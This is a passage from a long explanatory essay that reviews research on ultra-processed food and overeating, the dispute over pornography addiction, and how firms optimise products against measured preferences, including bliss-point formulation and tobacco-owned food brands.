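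These results favor the satiety hypothesis, but they do not show that palatability has a small effect. The researchers nearly doubled energy density but raised the share of hyperpalatable food only from 56% to 74%, and even the minimally processed diet got more than half its calories from such food. A larger difference in palatability might have had a larger effect. The results are also early. The registry entry for NIDDK's *Effect of Ultra-processed Versus Unprocessed Diets on Energy Metabolism* lists 66 people enrolled by the trial's end in August 2025.

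Eating speed has a separate effect on how much people eat. Nestle summarizes a trial by Hamano and colleagues in which people ate 813 more calories a day on an ultra-processed diet, which the researchers attributed to less chewing. Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025), in *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, tested texture more directly. They gave 41 adults in the Netherlands two diets for two weeks each, one with textures that people eat quickly and one with textures that slow them down. Both diets consisted almost entirely of ultra-processed food and had the same energy density, and people liked them equally, at about 70 points out of 100.

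Participants ate 369 fewer calories a day on the slow diet, with no meaningful difference in appetite. The effect lasted the full two weeks, and 37 of the 41 people ate at least 80 fewer calories a day. The researchers had told participants that the study was about protein, and only four guessed that it concerned texture or speed, so few could have been trying to please the researchers.

The slow diet also had less sugar and less fat, with fat supplying 22% of the calories offered, compared with 33% on the fast diet. A defender of the reward hypothesis could therefore argue that the fast diet contained more of the rewarding combination of fat and sugar. Adjusting for the fat served reduces the difference in intake from 369 to 310 calories, so fat probably explains only a small part of it. Speed is not the whole explanation either, because Hall's interim results include large differences in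 intake but no significant difference in eating speed.

Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025), in *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*, gave 55 adults in England with overweight or obesity two delivered diets to eat at home, each diet for eight weeks. Both diets followed national advice on healthy eating, but one was minimally processed and the other ultra-processed. People lost 2.06% of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05% on the ultra-processed one.

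Unlike the ward trial, this one gives each hypothesis some support. The ultra-processed food was more energy-dense, as the satiety hypothesis requires. But participants also rated its flavor higher, and their control over cravings improved more on the minimally processed diet, both of which fit the reward hypothesis. They also rated the minimally processed food lower for delivery and preparation, so inconvenience may have discouraged some eating. Ten people dropped out while on the minimally processed diet, and none while on the ultra-processed one. Some of the weight loss may therefore have happened because people were given food that they found less appealing and would not have kept eating.

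*Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk* reports that these trials lasted only two days to eight weeks, with about 10 to 55 people in each. Baerends let his gulls choose between eggs, but these trials did not offer participants a direct choice between foods. Hall's participants ate whichever diet the researchers assigned, so the results show how much people eat of the food they are given, not which food they would buy. The auction comes closer to testing choice, and it supports the reward hypothesis. The most likely interpretation is that reward has more influence on what people choose, while energy density and texture have more influence on how much they eat.

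### Dopamine after a milkshake

Popular accounts of junk food often describe a surge of dopamine like the one from a drug. Darcey and colleagues (2025) looked for that surge in 50 healthy adults, using a PET scanner to measure how much of an injected tracer bound to dopamine receptors in the striatum. Dopamine competes with the tracer for these receptors, so less tracer binds when the brain releases dopamine. Each person had one scan after an overnight fast and another beginning 30 minutes after they started drinking a 418-calorie milkshake high in fat and sugar.

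The average binding score was 2.9 in both scans (p = 0.62). Stimulant drugs reduce binding by about 10% to 20% when it is measured by the same method. People with more body fat did not respond differently from leaner people.

Darcey and colleagues suggest that the milkshake released some dopamine, but too little for the method to detect, and that the effect may be closer to nicotine's. Nicotine reduces binding by only about 5%, and two scans of the same person typically differ by about 6%. But averaging over 50 people removes much of that error. If the scans varied only by the usual amount, the average would be uncertain by about 2% either way, so a consistent 5% effect should have been visible. The average response was therefore probably smaller than nicotine's during the period the scan covered.

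The scan may have started too late to catch the response, which an earlier study suggested peaks about 20 minutes after the first sip. Darcey and colleagues reanalyzed the first half hour of the scan and found no sign of an early response, but this doesn't show what happened before the scan began. They argue that a long-lasting response should have been visible anyway, since nutrients in the gut raise dopamine for hours in rodents. Carnell, Steele and colleagues (2023), in *Milkshake Acutely Stimulates Dopamine Release in Ventral and Dorsal Striatum*, detected a response in a pilot study of people of healthy weight and people with severe obesity. Darcey and colleagues think such findings from small samples may be false positives.

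Responses varied widely between people. Those whose scans suggested dopamine release rated the milkshake at 73 out of 100 for pleasantness, compared with 48 for the others, and wanted more of it. People with larger dopamine responses also tended to eat more cookies at a later buffet. These patterns came from exploratory analyses with many comparisons, so some may be due to chance.

The result is evidence against a drug-sized surge, but it is a weaker test of the reward hypothesis because the researchers compared drinking a milkshake with having an empty stomach. Testing whether ultra-processed food causes an exaggerated response would require comparing it with ordinary food. A newer trial made that comparison using other measures. *Even when calories and nutrients match, ultraprocessed foods trigger a larger insulin surge* (Dolan, 2026) reports that an ultra-processed meal raised insulin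 more than a whole-food meal with nearly the same nutrients, and that the metabolic differences were associated with brain responses to pictures of food. Insulin is not a measure of reward, but the finding suggests that processing can affect the body in ways that nutrient content alone does not explain.

### The dispute over food addiction

Gearhardt and DiFeliceantonio have made the strongest case that some foods are addictive. They argue that highly processed foods meet the criteria the US Surgeon General used in 1988 to classify tobacco as addictive. Some people crave these foods and eat them compulsively, the foods affect mood, and animals and people will work to get them. None of the criteria requires a large surge of dopamine. Nicotine is addictive, yet some PET studies have failed to detect its effect on dopamine.

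Supporters add that the problem is concentrated in certain foods. *The battle over “food addiction”* argues that fat and sugar together are more likely to cause addictive overeating than fat alone, and notes that people usually eat less on diets high in fat but very low in carbohydrate. In a review that Darcey and colleagues cite, about 14% of adults outside clinics met the criteria for food addiction on the standard questionnaire, which adapts the symptoms of drug addiction to eating.

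The strongest argument against the idea of food addiction is that nobody has identified a substance in pizza comparable to the nicotine in tobacco. Fat and sugar are nutrients that people also eat in yogurt without losing control. Johannes Hebebrand and colleagues argued in 2014 that "eating addiction" would be a better name, because the evidence suggests addiction to a behavior rather than a substance. The food addiction questionnaire also overlaps heavily with binge eating disorder, so food addiction may be a new name for a condition that clinicians already recognize. In addition, everyone has to eat, and hunger makes food more attractive.

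Much of the disagreement depends on what makes something addictive. The scans are evidence against food addiction in typical people if the criterion is a drug-like action on the brain, but they matter much less if it is a pattern of craving and lost control. Darcey and colleagues excluded people with a history of disordered eating, and say their results are not a reason to discount the experience of those who struggle to control what they eat.

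The feeding trials suggest that addiction is not the main reason people overeat ultra-processed food. Changing the food's texture reduced intake in about nine out of ten of Forde's participants, far more than the share of adults who report addictive symptoms. The result does not settle whether a minority has an addiction. Speed also matters in drug addiction, since smoke delivers nicotine much faster than a patch does. Soft food that people eat quickly could therefore be both less filling and more habit-forming.

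### Eating more or moving less

People in rich countries are also less active than farmers and foragers, and this, rather than food, might explain their weight. Pontzer, Raichlen and colleagues (2012) tested this idea in *Hunter-Gatherer Energetics and Human Obesity* by measuring how much energy the Hadza use. They gave people water containing rare, heavier forms of hydrogen and oxygen. The hydrogen leaves the body in water, while the oxygen leaves in both water and carbon dioxide. The difference between the two rates shows how much carbon dioxide a person produces, and therefore how much energy they use.

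*Energy expenditure and obesity across the economic spectrum* (McGrosky, Luke and colleagues, 2025) compared daily energy expenditure in 4,213 adults from 34 populations, including foragers, herders, farmers and people in industrialized countries. People in richer populations used more energy each day because their bodies were larger. After adjustment for body size, age and sex, daily expenditure was about 6% lower in the most developed populations than in the least developed. The decline came from energy used at rest, perhaps because people in richer countries have fewer infections to fight. Energy used for physical activity did not fall significantly.

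Men in the most developed group had a body fat percentage 12.5 points higher than Hadza men. A difference in energy expenditure as large as the biggest gap between economic groups was associated with a difference of only about 1 point in men's body fat percentage and no statistically significant difference in women's. McGrosky and colleagues conclude that lower expenditure explains at most about a tenth of the extra fat, and they attribute most of the rest to eating more. Consistent with this, *Doubly labelled water assessment of energy expenditure* reports that the energy people spend on activity has not declined over the decades in which obesity has risen.

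McGrosky and colleagues inferred energy intake from energy use. The participants' weight was stable, so they must have absorbed about as much energy as they used. The results show that people in richer populations take in more energy, but not that eating more came before the weight gain, because a larger body needs more food to stay the same size. Activity could also affect weight through appetite, if active people regulate their hunger better. The study is good evidence that burning fewer calories is not the main reason people in rich countries gain weight, but weaker evidence about why they eat more.

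Ultra-processed food is one candidate. In the 25 populations with suitable data, people had more body fat where such food made up more of the diet, even after adjustment for expenditure and economic development. The amount of meat showed no such relationship. But these populations differ in many other ways, including food prices. Hall told Liebman that the United States produces 15,000 calories of corn, soy, wheat and rice per person per day, some of which becomes cheap ingredients for ultra-processed food. In the 2019 trial, the ingredients for a week of ultra-processed meals at 2,000 calories a day cost $106, compared with $151 for unprocessed ones. Participants did not pay for their food, so price cannot explain why they ate more on the ultra-processed diet. It could explain part of the difference between countries, even if ultra-processed food were no more rewarding and no less filling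 than other food.

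## Pornography and the dispute over addiction to it

Pornography offers no chance of conceiving a child, so in that respect it is more like a diet drink than rich food. People who describe it as a case of mismatch often make three claims together: that it is an exaggerated cue, that some people lose control over their use of it, and that it leads people to have fewer children. Each could be true without the others. For example, someone could lose control over their use of pornography because it is always available, even if they find it less attractive than a partner. Someone who preferred pornography to a partner could still have three children.

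### Exaggerated figures

*Pornography addiction* (Hilton, 2013) compares images of surgically enlarged breasts with the model butterflies that Dietrich Magnus built in the 1950s. In Magnus's experiments, male fritillaries chased a rotating drum whose colors flickered faster than any female's wings. Hilton, a neurosurgeon, argues that men likewise prefer the artificial to the natural, but he cites no experiment that gave people a comparable choice.

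Experiments on how people judge bodies fill part of this gap. In 2017 Slobodan Marković and Tara Bulut showed 456 people computer-generated female figures, with six versions each of the waist, buttocks and breasts, and asked which version they found most attractive and which they thought was average. Both sexes preferred a narrower waist and larger breasts and buttocks than they considered average. Peak shift predicts both this preference and its limits. When Piotr Sorokowski and Bogusław Pawłowski altered leg length in photographs, viewers preferred legs about 5% longer than average to much longer ones.

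High heels may exaggerate the differences between women's and men's walking. Paul Morris and colleagues (2013) filmed women walking in flat shoes and in heels, then reduced each film to moving points of light so viewers could judge the walk without seeing the shoes. Both men and women found the walk in heels more attractive. Heels shortened the women's stride and made their hips rotate and tilt more.

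David Lewis and colleagues offer a different explanation for the appeal of heels. They found that men prefer a lower back that curves at about 45 degrees, and that heels make a woman more attractive when they bring her closer to that angle. On this account, a curve beyond the preferred angle would not be more attractive. All these experiments asked people to judge images, so they show that people can prefer an exaggerated figure to an ordinary one, usually by a modest margin, but not that they can prefer an image to a real person.

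### A picture compared with a partner

Pornography would count as a supernormal stimulus only if it drew a stronger response than a real partner, who also provides touch, smell, warmth and reactions to what one does. A video provides only sight and sound, but it could still draw the stronger response if those two cues were strong enough, as the red rod did without looking much like a gull.

Laboratory studies usually don't compare sexual pictures with a real partner. Prause, Steele and colleagues (2015), in *Modulation of late positive potentials by sexual images in problem users*, found that sexual pictures produced a larger brain response than other pleasant pictures, such as those of skydiving, and that more explicit pictures produced a larger response than less explicit ones. These findings show only that sexual pictures are potent compared with other pictures, not that they are more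 potent than a partner.

One comparison that does include partners offers limited evidence against the idea that a partner is the weaker stimulus. The hormone prolactin rises after orgasm and may contribute to the feeling of having had enough. Stuart Brody and Tillmann Krüger reported in 2006 that the rise was 400% greater after intercourse than after masturbation. However, they combined data from separate experiments, and prolactin is an indirect measure of satisfaction.

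Frequent use also does not show that people prefer pornography to sex. Suppose a man would always choose sex with his partner over a video, but his partner is interested on only 6 evenings out of 30, and he watches a video on 15 of the others. He uses pornography two and a half times as often as he has sex, although he likes it less. To measure preference, researchers would need something like Baerends's test, in which a gull chose between two eggs, but practical and ethical obstacles make such a test difficult with people.

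Some writers on addiction avoid the problem by redefining supernormal stimuli. *Internet and Pornography Use During the COVID-19 Pandemic* describes a supranormal (supernormal) stimulus as an artificial stimulus that activates the brain's reward systems more than a natural one of a similar type. It credits the idea to Tinbergen, but he measured behavior, not brain activity. Even under the newer definition, someone would have to compare the brain's response to pornography with its response to a partner.

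### Novelty and availability

Arousal usually falls when people see the same sexual material repeatedly, and new material restores it. Paul Joseph and colleagues tested this in 2015 with 21 men, who watched films of the same woman in six sessions and a different woman in the seventh. With the new woman, the men ejaculated sooner and produced more semen, with more motile sperm. Their response to a new woman on film therefore included changes that could affect fertilization, even though no partner was present.

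*Neuroscience of Internet Pornography Addiction* (Love, Laier and colleagues, 2015) puts more weight on this novelty than on exaggerated bodies. A user can maintain or increase arousal with a click, and the paper argues that searching for something new activates the reward system too. To see why this could matter, suppose a new clip produces a response of 10, and each repeat produces a fifth less than the viewing before. Five viewings of one clip then total about 34, while five different clips total 50, because the response doesn't fade, even though no clip is stronger than the first.

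Men who report problems with pornography may be especially sensitive to novelty. In *Novelty, conditioning and attentional bias to sexual rewards*, Banca and colleagues found that men with compulsive sexual behavior had a stronger preference for new sexual images than other men. Activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate, a brain region involved in attention and motivation, also declined faster in these men when they saw an image repeatedly. The study compared the men at only one point in time, so either the preference or the heavy use could have come first.

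Pornography's novelty and availability make it a better example of distribution shift than of an exaggerated stimulus like the giant egg. Ancestral men would rarely, if ever, have seen dozens of unfamiliar naked women in an hour, so selection had little opportunity to shape a response to it. There is evidence that exaggerated features affect which images people prefer, but the preferences are small. The stronger claim that people prefer pornography to a partner remains untested.

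### The case for calling it an addiction

Hilton and Love both argue that addiction is a form of learning, and that drugs are only one way to produce it. In the theory Love and colleagues describe, a drug first causes a surge of dopamine in the brain's reward system, and the person learns to repeat whatever caused it. The system then becomes less sensitive, so the person feels bad without the drug and takes it for relief. Finally, learned cues produce craving while self-control weakens. Love and colleagues think that online pornography can produce the same sequence. By withdrawal they mean mainly anxiety, irritability and low mood, so the absence of physical symptoms would not refute their claim.

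Hilton adds evidence from animals. A protein called DeltaFosB builds up in the reward system of rodents that take drugs, and also in rodents that eat or mate excessively. When researchers raised its level artificially, the animals consumed more of these rewards. Hilton also describes two people who spend hours every night at their computers, one looking for the perfect sexual clip and the other playing poker. Neither can stop, though their work and relationships suffer. American psychiatrists would call only the poker player addicted, which Hilton considers inconsistent.

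The poker example is a fair challenge to the view that only substances can be addictive. The argument from brain changes is weaker. Hilton points out that juggling, music and learning the streets of London also alter the brain, and that mice with extra DeltaFosB run more on a wheel. If so, such changes are signs of learning and do not show that someone has a disease. In *Neuroscience research fails to support claims*, Reid, Carpenter and Fong say that an earlier article by Hilton and a coauthor used misleading interpretations of neuroscience to assert that pornography damages the brain. Ley, Prause and Finn (2014) were harsher, and called treatment practices for "porn addiction" pseudoscientific.

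### Wanting, liking and the brain scans

One theory of addiction makes a more specific prediction, that addicts come to want a drug more without liking it more. Voon, Mole and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Neural Correlates of Sexual Cue Reactivity*, comparing 19 men whose compulsive sexual behavior centered on online pornography with 19 other men of similar age. In a brain scanner, the men watched nine-second clips showing sexually explicit scenes, milder erotic scenes, exciting sports, money or landscapes. Outside the scanner, they rated how much each clip increased their desire and how much they liked it.

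The men with compulsive behavior reported more desire after the explicit clips, but not significantly more liking. The clips also produced more activity in their ventral striatum, amygdala and dorsal anterior cingulate, three regions that respond to drug cues in people with addictions. These results do not clearly separate wanting from liking, however. The p-value was 0.032 for desire and 0.079 for liking, and with 19 men in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference in liking. After the milder clips, such as a clothed woman dancing, the men with compulsive behavior reported more liking but not more desire.

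The groups also differed in how much sexual material they watched, about 13 hours a week for the men with compulsive behavior and less than two for the others. A third group of equally heavy users without problems would have helped to show whether the brain differences reflected loss of control or just frequent use.

*Ventral Striatal Reactivity in Compulsive Sexual Behaviors* (Gola and Draps, 2018) describes an experiment that separated the cue from the reward. Gola and colleagues (2017) scanned 28 men seeking treatment for problematic pornography use and 24 other men. Each man saw a symbol showing whether he could earn an erotic picture or money, responded, and then saw the result. Compared with the other men, those seeking treatment had a stronger response in the ventral striatum to symbols that predicted erotic pictures, but not to the pictures themselves or to symbols that predicted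 money. Men who were more sensitive to the erotic symbols also showed more motivation to see the pictures. This fits the theory well, since the response to the symbol measures wanting and the response to the picture comes closer to measuring liking.

### A weaker response, read two ways

Prause and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about addiction. They recruited 55 men and women who reported problems controlling their viewing and 67 who did not. Everyone saw 225 pictures for one second each while electrodes on the scalp recorded the late positive potential, a brain wave that grows larger when a picture engages a person's motivation. Users of cocaine, heroin and nicotine show a larger wave when they see pictures of their drug. In people with viewing problems, the difference in wave size between sexual and other pictures was smaller than in the controls, especially among those with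 a strong desire for sex with a partner.

Prause and colleagues read this as evidence against addiction, because problem users should have responded more strongly. They considered whether frequent viewers had become used to such pictures, or whether people who wanted to control their viewing had suppressed their reactions. The participants may also have had milder problems than patients, since they watched for only 3.8 hours a week and an ethics board had barred the researchers from recruiting people in treatment.

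Gola replied in *Decreased LPP for sexual images in problematic pornography users* (2016) that the result may be consistent with addiction, depending on the model. A photograph of a cigarette is only a cue for a smoker, but a sexual picture is also the reward for someone who uses pornography. If addiction strengthens the response to cues but dulls the response to rewards, people addicted to pornography could be expected to respond less strongly to the picture.

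This distinction is reasonable, but it risks letting any result count as evidence of addiction. Supporters of the addiction theory cite the stronger response to explicit videos in Voon's study, yet those videos were rewards, just as Prause's pictures were. Gola's 2017 experiment is more informative because the theory predicts different results for the symbol and the picture.

The newest experiment, *Persistent appetitive memory in problematic pornography users* (Kampa, Krikova and colleagues, 2026), also used neutral symbols. It compared 23 men whose use met at least five of nine criteria for an internet use disorder with 35 users who met no more than one. In the scanner, one geometric shape often came before a pornographic picture, another before a picture of money and a third before a picture from a game, while a fourth never came before a picture. The researchers then showed the shapes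 without any pictures, which normally weakens the learned association, and repeated this about a week later.

A week later, the problem users still found the pornography shape more pleasant, relative to the fourth shape, than the other men did, a large difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. When they saw it, their skin also conducted electricity better, a sign of arousal, and a part of the brain that evaluates rewards was more active. If everyday cues such as a phone or an empty room work the same way, a lasting association could help explain why people relapse.

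Kampa and colleagues conclude that problematic pornography use is a behavioral addiction. They have good evidence for persistent learning, but the learning was not entirely specific to pornography. A week later, the shape paired with money also produced a stronger skin response in problem users, and the difference between the groups was slightly larger than for the shape paired with pornography. The study had fewer problem users than planned, and it cannot show whether unusual learning led to the problematic use or resulted from it.

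| What people saw | Problem users in the study | Their response, compared with other people's |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit videos | 19 men | Stronger |
| Symbols predicting erotic pictures | 28 men | Stronger |
| The erotic pictures themselves | The same 28 men | No different |
| Sexual pictures shown for one second | 55 men and women | Weaker, mainly in those with high desire |
| Shapes paired with pornography a week earlier | 23 men | Stronger |

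Overall, the results suggest greater responsiveness to learned cues, but the findings for sexual material itself are inconsistent. The studies' methods differ too much to settle the matter by counting results on each side. *Online Porn Addiction*, a 2019 review, warns that most of the data come from small groups of heterosexual men studied at a single time, and *Sex differences in compulsive sexual behavior disorder* notes that brain imaging studies remain few.

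### Diagnosis and prevalence

Doctors can diagnose loss of control over sexual behavior without deciding whether it is an addiction. The World Health Organization's manual, ICD-11, lists compulsive sexual behavior disorder as an impulse-control disorder. The diagnosis requires a failure to control sexual urges that persists for six months or more and causes marked distress or serious problems in the person's life. It covers all kinds of sexual behavior, though pornography use is the most common complaint. *The development of the Compulsive Sexual Behavior Disorder Scale (CSBD-19)* presents a questionnaire based on the ICD-11 guidelines, with five parts: control, the importance of sex in the person's life, relapse, dissatisfaction and negative consequences.

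The American manual has no equivalent. A "hypersexual disorder" was considered for DSM-5 in 2013 but left out, largely because data were limited, and *Aggravation of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Due to Excessive Porn Consumption* notes that the 2022 revision did not add one. Neither manual classifies the condition as an addiction.

The label affects what researchers look for, though it matters less to a patient than whether treatment works. Impulse-control accounts emphasize stable traits such as impulsivity, while addiction accounts emphasize learned cues. Kampa and colleagues argue for an addiction account partly because impulsivity is only weakly associated with how severe a person's pornography problem is.

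The broadest estimate of how many people have such problems comes from the International Sex Survey, which questioned 82,243 people in 42 countries. Bőthe and colleagues analyzed it in *Problematic pornography use across countries, genders, and sexual orientations* (2024). According to the campaign group Culture Reframed, which quotes the paper, between 3.2% and 16.6% of people were at risk of problematic use, depending on the questionnaire. Of those at risk, 4% to 10% had sought treatment, and another 21% to 37% had not done so because of obstacles such as stigma or expense. The rest, more than half, apparently did not want treatment.

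A questionnaire can easily overestimate an uncommon problem. Suppose 20 people in every 1,000 have the disorder, and a questionnaire identifies 18 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 980. It will flag 67 people, or 6.7%, more than three times the true rate of 2%. The survey also relied on volunteers, who may differ from people who decline to answer questions about sex.

Other surveys of the broader disorder give figures near the lower end of that range. *Evaluation and treatment of compulsive sexual behavior* cites a study of 4,633 people in the general German population in which 4.9% of men and 3.0% of women had met the criteria at some time in their lives. In *Compulsive sexual behavior disorder and paraphilic disorders*, 5.4% of 5,227 Brazilian volunteers scored above the cutoff for high risk. There is therefore good evidence that a minority of people report losing control over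 sexual behavior, often pornography use, but the size of that minority is uncertain by a factor of several.

### Distress and disapproval

A man who watches pornography for an hour a week is more likely to say he is addicted if he believes it is a sin and has promised to stop than if he thinks it harmless. The psychologist Joshua Grubbs and colleagues call this conflict between moral beliefs and behavior moral incongruence, and argue that it can make people feel addicted even when they use little pornography.

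In a nationally representative sample of 2,075 Americans that Grubbs, Shane Kraus and Samuel Perry reported on in 2019, about 11% of men and 3% of women agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted to pornography. This belief was more common among people who used more pornography, but also among those who were more religious or disapproved of their own use. In a review published the same year, Grubbs and Perry concluded that moral incongruence, which here means using pornography while morally disapproving of it, predicted whether people thought they had a problem much better than their amount of use did.

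Critics such as Matthias Brand and colleagues, also writing in 2019, doubt that moral conflict and genuine loss of control are separate conditions. Repeatedly failing to stop may lead someone to disapprove of the habit, and people with drug addictions can be ashamed of them too. Karol Lewczuk and colleagues found that people in Poland who disapproved of their own gaming or social media use were also more likely to feel addicted to it, so the link between disapproval and feeling addicted is not unique to pornography or to sexual morality.

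The two accounts are compatible if some people lose control, others mainly feel guilty, and many do both. ICD-11 allows for this, since distress that comes entirely from moral disapproval is not enough for a diagnosis. Experiments do not always separate loss of control from guilt. Prause and colleagues admitted only people who said they were fine with their own pornography use to the control group, so the groups could have differed in disapproval as well as in control over their use. If disapproving viewers suppressed their reactions, that could help explain the weaker brain response.

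### Seven days without pornography

Hilton complains that skeptics demand an impossible experiment that would expose one group of children to pornography and protect another. People accepted that tobacco is addictive without such an experiment. But researchers can ethically ask adults to stop using pornography, and addiction theories predict that regular users who stop will feel some form of withdrawal.

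David Fernandez and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 176 students who used pornography at least three times a week to abstain for seven days or continue as usual. About two-thirds were women. The students reported their cravings, moods and possible withdrawal symptoms every day. On average, abstaining had no significant effect on any of these measures, and the researchers' main test did not show a larger effect in students with more severe problems.

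In a further analysis, abstaining did increase craving among students who both scored high on problematic use and had been using pornography daily. Addiction would be most likely in this group, but the researchers had not planned the analysis, so another trial needs to confirm the result. The trial is good evidence that most regular users do not experience noticeable withdrawal within a week. It is much weaker evidence about people who seek treatment, or about symptoms that take longer to appear.

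### Partners, sex and children

Prause's problem users reported more partners in the past year than the controls did, 3.3 compared with 2.0, and a stronger desire for sex with a partner. If pornography replaced partners, heavy users should have less sex. A strong sex drive could explain both their viewing and their number of partners. Voon's participants give more reason for concern, because 11 of the 19 men with compulsive behavior said that heavy use had reduced their libido or erections with women but not with pornography. This is the closest the brain studies come to showing a stronger response to pornography than to a partner. But the men were judging the cause of their own difficulties, and the researchers had selected them for having serious problems.

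Larger studies do not suggest this is typical. Grubbs and Gola reported in 2019 that men who considered their pornography use a problem tended to report more erectile difficulties, but how much pornography men used had little connection with these difficulties. They found no clear evidence that pornography use led to erectile problems over time.

Marie-Pier Vaillancourt-Morel and colleagues (2020) followed 217 couples with daily questionnaires for 35 days. Couples were more likely to have sex on days when a woman used pornography, and less likely to on days when a man with a female partner used it. The daily records don't establish what caused these patterns. The man's use might have replaced sex, or he might have used pornography because his partner was away or not interested.

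Studies over several years face a similar difficulty. Perry and Cyrus Schleifer (2018) used a US survey that interviewed the same people repeatedly. Married people who began using pornography between interviews had an estimated 11% chance of divorce by the next interview, compared with 6% for those who did not. The researchers adjusted for many other differences, but an unhappy marriage could lead to both pornography use and divorce. Linda Muusses and colleagues (2015) found influence in both directions among Dutch newlyweds. Husbands who used more pornography went on to have somewhat worse relationships, and husbands with worse relationships went on to use more pornography.

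None of these studies measured how many children people had. *Pornography Use Could Lead to Addiction* reports that pornography use among Chinese college students was associated with differences in sex hormones and semen. The study was exploratory, and pornography use was also associated with masturbation, which temporarily lowers sperm counts. Differences in semen also don't necessarily affect how many children a man eventually has.

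Even a real reduction in sex might have little effect on births. A couple who want two children could have sex 40 times a year instead of 60 and still have both. A male wasp that ejaculates on an orchid may lose a chance to mate, but a man who watches a video while his partner is away probably does not. Reproduction is more likely to suffer if pornography makes single people less inclined to look for a partner. To test that, researchers would have to follow single people for years, record their pornography use and their wish for a partner from the start, and count the children they have.

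## Commercial product design as a search against human preferences

A pornography website can record which clips visitors open and how long they watch, but not whether they are glad they watched the next day. Other firms have similar records of sales, clicks or ratings, and can use them to improve a product by trial and error. They make several versions, keep the one people choose most, and repeat the process with new versions of it. Such a search can find a stimulus that no designer would have thought of.

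### Images that excite a neuron

A laboratory can run this search without any customers. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, ran it on neurons in a part of the monkey brain that helps to recognize objects. Their pictures came from a program that turns a list of 4,096 numbers into an image. It had learned from more than a million photographs what images usually look like. The search had five steps:

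1. Start with 40 images of random gray textures.
2. Show each image to the monkey for a tenth of a second and count how often the neuron fires.
3. Keep the ten lists of numbers whose images produced the most firing.
4. Make 30 new lists by mixing and randomly altering the more successful ones.
5. Return to step 2, for up to 250 rounds over one to three hours.

The researchers did this 46 times in six monkeys, and in 45 cases the neurons' response to the evolving images changed significantly, almost always by growing stronger. They also showed ordinary pictures, such as faces and places. Responses to the best evolved image and the best ordinary one differed significantly in 25 experiments, and the evolved image produced the stronger response in 24 of those. Many of these stronger evolved images didn't resemble any particular object. For one neuron, which responded best to monkeys' faces and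 torsos among 2,550 natural images, the evolved image was a brown shape topped by a pinkish patch with dark spots.

The algorithm used only the neuron's firing, with no information about its connections. The monkeys only looked at a fixed point, so the experiment doesn't show that any animal would choose these images over others. A larger collection of photographs might also have included a natural image that made the neuron fire more. The researchers tested this more thoroughly in an artificial neural network, where most evolved images produced stronger responses than any of more than 1.4 million pictures.

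### The same loop in a firm

A firm replaces the neuron's firing with something its customers do.

| Product | What the firm can measure | What the buyer may also want |
|---|---|---|
| Snack | Taste ratings, repeat purchases | Good health |
| Media feed | Clicks, replies, time spent | Reliable news, and time for other things |
| Chatbot | Approval ratings, return visits | Accurate advice, including unwelcome advice |

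These measures are reasonable proxies, since people usually buy what they like and leave what they dislike. Problems arise when a change raises one of them but worsens something the firm does not measure.

This can happen without anyone at the firm intending it. Suppose a team makes 100 changes to an app, and each one raises the time people spend on it by 1% but lowers their satisfaction by 0.5%. After all 100, people spend 2.7 times as long on the app and are about 39% less satisfied. If the team tracks only time, every change will look like a small success and the team will never see the loss. The producer in the earlier example, which replaced nutrient with sweetness, could go wrong in the same way.

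Customers are harder to exploit than neurons, however. They get bored, complain, read reviews and switch to other products.

### Finding the bliss point

The food industry has used a mathematical version of this loop for decades. Its best-known practitioner is Howard Moskowitz, a psychologist who began by studying soldiers' rations for the US Army. A developer makes samples with different amounts of sugar, salt and fat, and asks people to rate them. The developer then fits a response surface, an equation that predicts liking from the recipe, and adjusts the recipe to the point where predicted liking is highest, which Moskowitz calls the bliss point.

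Suppose the salt stays fixed, and the ratings for a snack fit this equation:

$$L = 50 + 5s + 2f - s^2 - f^2 + sf$$

L is the liking score out of 100, and s and f are the grams of sugar and fat added to each serving. The squared terms lower the score when there is too much of either ingredient. The last term means that extra sugar is more welcome when there is more fat, and vice versa.

| Sugar | Fat | Predicted liking |
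|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 56.25 |
| 4 | 3 | 63 |
| 6 | 3 | 59 |

Without fat, the best amount of sugar is 2.5 grams. When both can vary, the best combination is 4 grams of sugar and 3 grams of fat, which a developer who adjusted only the sugar would miss. Ingredients interact in real foods too. For a drink made in Malawi, *Development and Optimization of Peanut-Based Beverages* reports an equation that predicts scores of 5.8 and 5.6 for the two components alone, but about 7.6 for the recommended mixture.

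*The Extraordinary Science of Addictive Junk Food* (Moss, 2013) describes Moskowitz's search for a new flavor of Dr Pepper. His team prepared 61 formulas and ran 3,904 tastings in four American cities. As the amount of flavoring increased, liking rose, stayed fairly flat near its peak, and then fell. The company could therefore use 1.69 milliliters of the sugary flavoring instead of 2 without making the drink less appealing, which would save millions of dollars.

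The method maximizes whatever score its user chooses. *Optimization of Formulation Parameters for Reduced-Fat Katima with Improved Nutritional Quality* describes using it to develop a food with less fat. Even a liking score does not measure how much people will eat. Moskowitz found that soldiers enjoyed turkey tetrazzini but soon tired of it. They were never excited by white bread but could eat a lot of it. According to Moss, successful snacks and soft drinks are appealing but have no dominant flavor for people to tire of.

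Moss presents the industry's methods as a conscious effort to get people hooked. Olson (2013) replied in *Sweet savage food marketing at the New York Times* that the evidence in Moss's article did not support the word "addiction". The tastings show that firms search carefully for what people like, but not that the resulting foods make people overeat. In the feeding trials, energy density and texture had clearer effects on intake than liking did.

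### Foods from tobacco-owned brands

From the 1980s, the tobacco companies Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds owned some of the largest American food companies. Critics suspect that the tobacco companies applied their extensive knowledge of selling habit-forming products to food.

Fazzino, Jun and colleagues (2023), in *US tobacco companies selectively disseminated hyper-palatable foods into the US food system*, looked for signs of this in the foods' nutrients. They used internal industry documents to identify tobacco-owned brands, and government data to find the nutrient content of 105 foods from those brands and 587 other foods. Like Hall's group in its second trial, they classified foods as hyperpalatable based on combinations of nutrients. For example, a food qualified if fat supplied more than 25% of its calories and sodium made up at least 0.30% of its weight.

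Between 1988 and 2001, foods from tobacco-owned brands were 29% more likely than others to meet this fat and sodium definition, and 80% more likely to meet a similar one for carbohydrate and sodium. The researchers did not report a similar difference for foods high in fat and sugar. By 2018, after the tobacco companies had sold their food businesses, such foods were common regardless of who had owned the brand, and more than 57% of foods met the fat and sodium definition.

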